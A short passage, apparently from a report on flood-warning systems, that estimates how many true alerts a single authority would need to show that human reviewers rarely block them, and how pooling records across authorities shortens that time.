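One authority may have too few events to do this alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that reviewers block fewer than 6 per cent of true alerts (the break-even point in the flood example), it would need 49 true alerts with none blocked. At two floods a year, that would take almost 25 years. Fifty similar authorities that pooled their records could do it in about six months.
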